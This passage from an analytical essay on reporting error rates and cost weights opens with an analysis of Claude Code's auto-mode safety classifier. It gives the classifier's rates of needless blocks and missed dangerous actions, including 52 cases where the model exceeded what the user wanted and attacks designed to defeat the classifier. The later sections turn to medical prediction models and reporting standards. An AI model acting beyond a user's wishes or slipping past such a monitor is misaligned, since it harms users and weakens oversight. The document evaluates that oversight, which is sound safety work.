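| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions in sessions by Anthropic's employees. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the model had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the first stage missed 1.8% and both stages together missed 5.7%.

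Adding the second stage therefore increases false executions but greatly reduces false refusals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false execution is than a false refusal, and on how many of the reviewed actions are dangerous. If 1% are dangerous, or 100 in 10,000, the first stage alone would block about 842 harmless actions and allow 6.6 dangerous ones, while both stages together would block about 40 and allow 17. The second stage would then prevent 802 false refusals and add 10.4 false executions, so it is worthwhile if a false execution is less than 802/10.4, or about 77, times as bad as a false refusal.

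The same method gives the other switch points:

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Allow everything if w is below | Use both stages if w is between | Use the first stage alone if w is between | Block everything if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.09 and 15 | 15 and 263 | 263 |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.48 and 77 | 77 and 1,370 | 1,370 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 4.8 and 778 | 778 and 13,850 | 13,850 |

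If 1% of the actions are dangerous, using both stages makes sense only if w is at most 77. Anthropic says a needless block leads to a single retry, and that the model then usually finds another way to do the task. Deleting a production database is surely worse than 77 retries, which would favour using the first stage alone. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, the limit rises to 778, and using both stages is easier to defend.

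Needless blocks also do more harm as they add up. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If 8.5% of harmless actions are blocked, a session would reach twenty needless blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, while at 0.4% it would take about 5,000. Frequent interruptions could make long tasks impractical and push users back to approving everything by habit. A needless block under the first stage alone therefore does more harm than one retry, which lowers w. Anthropic says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who let the model run without checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

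Few users seem to review that carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the test replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

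Those figures cover only one of the two errors, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not publish a new rate of needless blocks with them. It also reports that changes to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks designed to defeat it, but warns that these aren't the rates for ordinary use. The cost ratios above therefore still use the earlier figures.

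We may be able to compare auto mode with human review without choosing a ratio. Users refuse about 3% of permission requests. If they wrongly refuse more than 0.4% of the harmless ones, and auto mode's earlier rate still holds, auto mode makes fewer errors of both kinds and is better at any w. Anthropic could check this by publishing how many of the refused requests were harmless. The people in the test were also working on code that wasn't their own, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own projects.

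## What to report so that readers can apply their own weights

Readers can calculate switch points for Claude Code's auto mode because Anthropic published both error rates and the number of cases behind each. For SentryBench, they have to work backwards from the harm figures to find the weights. A good report spares them this work. Someone who rejects the authors' weights should be able to put in others and get the new answer with simple arithmetic. That takes seven items:

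| What to report | What readers can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Counts of both errors, and the number of cases in which each could occur | Work out the cost at another weight |
| The base rate in the data and in intended use | Tell whether the switch points will hold in practice |
| The weights, who set them, how and when | Judge whose values they are and whether the results influenced them |
| The range of weights tested and the reason for it | Distinguish a range based on harm from one that favours a particular rule |
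| Switch points with uncertainty intervals | See which disagreements about the weights matter |
| Whether analysts re-decided cases or only re-scored them | Know whether the results assume a new threshold for each weight |
| Results for groups with different stakes | Find out whether the best rule differs between groups |

### Errors and base rates

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* reports how many donated kidneys with a KDPI below 85% XGBoost flagged correctly and how many it flagged needlessly. The paper's β is the weight on needlessly moving an easy-to-place kidney relative to keeping a hard-to-place one in order. With β at 0.5, XGBoost flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 hard kidneys and 1,870 of the 13,612 easy ones. These decisions are therefore better than keeping every kidney in order if β is below 3,300/1,870, or about 1.8. A reader who had only the rates, 66.7% and 13.7%, couldn't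 calculate this threshold. Dividing them gives 4.9, which is too high because there were almost three times as many easy kidneys as hard ones.

Counts from a study with an unusual base rate can also mislead. In *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, 33.8% of patients had sepsis, compared with a realistic 5% to 15% in an emergency department. If the test's error rates stayed the same, every switch point, expressed as the cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm, would be about 3 to 10 times higher in the emergency department. The error rates would probably change too, because the study's case-control design didn't include the usual mix of patients. The researchers warn that their net benefit is inflated and that their thresholds don't transfer to practice.

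Many reviews of medical tests don't give readers a base rate. *Data sources and methods used to determine pretest probabilities* examined 59 reviews of test accuracy from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Of their 308 meta-analyses, 160 (51.9%) used no estimate of how likely the disease was before the test. Most of the 160 came from 16 reviews, though, and 39 of the 59 reviews used an estimate throughout.

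### Where the weights came from

A weight can depend heavily on who sets it. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* describes a workshop where 20 people with healthcare backgrounds divided 100 points among five criteria for judging drugs. They later split into groups of four to agree on joint weights. One group gave the drug's therapeutic effect 5 points and another gave it 60. If a report printed either number without its source, readers wouldn't know about this disagreement.

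*International lessons in new methods for grading and integrating cost effectiveness evidence* summarises a review of studies that scored health programmes on several weighted criteria. The counts add up to 14 studies, four of which did not report their weights.

### Whether the threshold moved with the weights

The ovarian tumour model described by Van Calster and colleagues shows why a report should state whether analysts re-decided the cases when they changed the weights. At a threshold of 10%, the model recommends advanced surgery for 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, it undertreats 20 cancers and avoids 296 needless operations. If the threshold stays at 10%, the model is better only if undertreating a cancer is less than 14.8 times (296/20) as bad as a needless operation.

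The clinicians' range of thresholds started at 5%, where undertreating a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless operation. With that weight, the decisions made at 10% do as much harm as 20 × 19 + 164 = 544 needless operations, while advanced surgery for everyone does as much harm as 460. The published decision curve still shows the model ahead over the clinicians' whole range because the curve uses a new threshold for each weight. A hospital that left the threshold at 10% wouldn't get the benefit the curve shows at 5%.

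### What existing standards require

Four sets of guidance in health research cover parts of this list. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items to report in studies that develop or test prediction models. They include the number of people who had the outcome, performance estimates with confidence intervals (including for key subgroups), and where to find the study protocol or a statement that there wasn't one.

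The checklist by Collins and colleagues requires authors who develop a model to explain how they identified any thresholds for classifying people. This item doesn't apply to studies that only test an existing model, even though a hospital may rely on such a study when deciding whether to adopt the model. The checklist also has no item for cost weights or the range of thresholds tested. Authors do have to justify their choice of performance measures, so they could explain the weights there. Collins and colleagues describe their recommendations as a minimum.

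Health economists have to value consequences, and their reporting standard covers weights better. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 items. Authors should report every input with its range and references, whose values they used, and how they measured those values. They should also say whether they had an analysis plan, describe effects on different groups, and explain how uncertainty affects the findings. CHEERS applies to clinical decision rules as well as drugs, so it can cover the purchase of a prediction model. However, no item covers why authors chose a particular range. CHEERS requires the date of the cost estimates, which may differ from the date when somebody fixed the weights.

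The professional society ISPOR has guidance for *multi-criteria decision analysis*, which scores options on several criteria and combines the scores using weights. In *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making*, Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues (2016) tell analysts to report and justify their weighting method, check the weights, and justify their uncertainty analysis. They suggest asking people to explain their answers, and either repeating the questions or reading the analyst's interpretation back to them. They also recommend showing people the final results and the trade-offs behind them. These checks are sensible, but Marsh and colleagues acknowledge having little experience to draw on. Their checklist doesn't include the date when people set the weights.

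In the earlier full version of the guidance later published in final form as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition. They want medical reasons for the decision threshold and suggest choosing a range of thresholds with clinicians. A decision curve over that range lets readers look up the result for their own weight, so this guidance comes closest to what they need. But the recommended set doesn't include error counts, and sensitivity and specificity are optional.

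Van Calster and colleagues also exempt measures of clinical utility from their advice to report confidence intervals, because researchers disagree about whether to use intervals for these measures. Some fear that readers will reject a better model because its advantage isn't statistically significant. Authors can avoid this by giving an interval for the switch point and explaining that it shows how precise the estimate is and isn't a test that a rule must pass before it is used.

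None of the four lists of required items includes switch points or a statement of whether the analysts re-decided cases. TRIPOD+AI comes close to covering groups with different stakes, but its example is sociodemographic groups, and people of the same age and sex can have very different stakes.

### How well authors report thresholds

Decision curves are now common. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* counts more than 1,500 papers in 2022 with the term in their abstracts. *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors* (Capogrosso and Vickers, 2019) checked a sample of published analyses for common mistakes and found that 81% clearly reported the clinical decision at issue and 92% interpreted the curve correctly. The 19% that didn't clearly report the decision left readers unable to judge any threshold, because the harms depend on what doctors will do. Reporting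 the decision doesn't by itself justify a threshold, so at most 81% gave readers enough to assess one.

The survey found a bigger problem with *overfitting*, which makes a model look better on the data used to build it than on new data. Among studies that corrected their other results for overfitting, 61% did not make clear whether they had also corrected the decision curve.

A better checklist would help only if authors used it properly. Husereau and colleagues cite a study of 50 articles that referred to the earlier version of CHEERS. Only 42% of the articles used it appropriately (95% confidence interval 28% to 56%). The sample was small and not random, but Husereau and colleagues report similar rates for other major guidelines.

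### Choosing the range after seeing the results

Authors can make either of the payment office's rules look robust by choosing which range of ratios to report. Rule A is better at every ratio from 1 to 10, and rule B is better at every ratio from 10 to 100, so a supplier of either rule could report only the favourable range and truthfully say that its rule was better throughout.

Some published methods build in this problem, perhaps unintentionally. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defined the reasonable range as the interval between the points where the model's curve crosses the curves of the two simple strategies. As with the nutritional risk model described earlier, the model could hardly fail on a range chosen this way.

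In *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, the threshold range extends 20 percentage points on either side of the 67.5% base rate, from 47.5% to 87.5%. This treats a false alarm as between 0.9 and 7 times as bad as a missed impairment. Few people would accept those weights for a screening test if a positive result led only to another assessment. The range also favours the models, because a calibrated model has its largest lead over the simple strategies at the base rate. The study does report confidence intervals for the differences in net benefit between models, which is good practice. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires* instead notes that the interval around its best model overlaps the curves of the others. That overlap justifies caution, but an interval for the difference would show more directly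 whether one model was better for the same patients.

Authors can prevent selective reporting by fixing the range of weights and its justification in a dated protocol before they analyse the results. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing protocols to prevent "performance hacking". Authors who follow TRIPOD+AI disclose whether they prepared a protocol, but the protocol doesn't have to include a range of weights. If authors later have good reason to change the range, they can report both versions and explain the change.

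Authors could commit in a protocol to a range that isn't sensible, such as one centred on the base rate. A protocol also gives less protection when the data are already public, because readers can't check what researchers saw in them beforehand. Li and colleagues, for example, specified their range of 5% to 30% in advance but used a well-known public dataset. Publishing each prediction and outcome is a stronger safeguard, because anyone can then apply a different range. Van Calster and colleagues did this for all 894 women in their example.

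### A model report for the payment office

The office could report its comparison like this:

> We compared rules A and B on 1,000 requests received in January. Of the 900 warranted requests, A refused 20 and B refused 90. Of the 100 unwarranted requests, A paid 10 and B paid 3. We re-scored these decisions at different weights without adjusting either rule. On 2 February, before seeing these results, seven managers and customer representatives each said how many blocked genuine payments they would accept to stop one fraudulent payment. Their answers ranged from 5 to 40, with a median of 20, so we tested weights across that range.

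| Change of policy | Worthwhile if the ratio is above | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From paying everyone to rule A | 0.22 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| From rule A to rule B | 10 | 4.6 to 26 |
| From rule B to refusing everyone | 270 | 92 to 1,300 |

> We recommend rule B. At a ratio of 20, its errors are as costly as 150 blocked genuine payments, compared with 220 for rule A. This recommendation is uncertain because 20 is within the audit's interval for the ratio at which B becomes better than A. We expect 5% to 10% of next year's requests to be unwarranted. If the share falls below about 5.3% and the error rates stay the same, A will be better at a ratio of 20. Customer representatives asked for separate results for rent and wages. Among 300 genuine rent and wage requests, A refused 5 and B refused 60, while B stopped only one more fraudulent payment. Using A for these requests and B for the rest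 would reduce the total cost to 115. Because this result depends on so few fraudulent payments, we will check it in the next audit.

The interval from 4.6 to 26 is calculated from the 77 requests on which the rules differ, 70 of them genuine and 7 fraudulent, assuming that B refuses every request that A refuses. An audit of 2,000 requests with the same error rates would narrow the interval to about 5.8 to 19, which would just exclude the office's ratio of 20, so a second audit might settle the choice. If the office has to choose now, B still has the lower estimated cost.

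Totals can hide differences between types of request. For rent and wages, B blocks 55 more genuine payments to stop one more fraud, so the switch point is 55, which is higher than anyone's ratio. For all other requests, B blocks 15 more genuine payments to stop six more frauds, so the switch point is 2.5. The case for treating the two groups differently is even stronger if blocking a rent payment does more harm than blocking other payments.

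### If the range leaves the choice open

Even a range of ratios as wide as 5 to 40 rules out two of the office's four policies. Allowing for sampling error, paying everyone makes sense only at ratios below 0.36, and refusing everyone only at ratios above 92. Nobody who took part in setting the weights can defend either policy, so the remaining choice is between A and B.

Sometimes one option is worse than another at every weight because it makes more errors of both kinds. With β at 0.5, the calibrated KDPI flagged 485 fewer hard-to-place kidneys than XGBoost and needlessly flagged 1,111 more easy ones, so no value of β could make these decisions better than XGBoost's.

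If the answers had run from 0.1 to 500, the range would be too wide to rule out any of the office's four policies. More data on payments wouldn't help much. The office would first need to find out whether people disagreed about the harm or had understood the question differently.

### When authors should recommend one weight

Authors can also use a sensitivity analysis to avoid choosing a weight, even though somebody has to choose one. A payment office has to pay, refuse or ask about each request, so it can't apply a range of ratios. If the report doesn't recommend a weight, staff may keep the software's default, which has its own weight built in.

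Authors should recommend a single weight when they are setting a policy or advising the people who will, and the best rule changes within the plausible range of weights. A screening programme, for example, needs one cut-off for everyone. Suppliers should do the same when they ship a product with a default threshold, because many customers will never change it. The report should give the reason for the recommendation and name the people who approved it. It should also include the results for other weights, so that readers who disagree can see what would change. The kidney study does part of this by using β = 0.5 for its main results and showing other values as well.

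Researchers don't need to choose a single weight when their readers face different stakes. A paper on a medical test for use in many countries can report the error counts and the switch points (the weights at which the best rule changes), so that each health service can apply its own weights. Researchers also don't need to choose an exact weight if the same rule is best throughout a well-justified range, because they can just recommend that rule.
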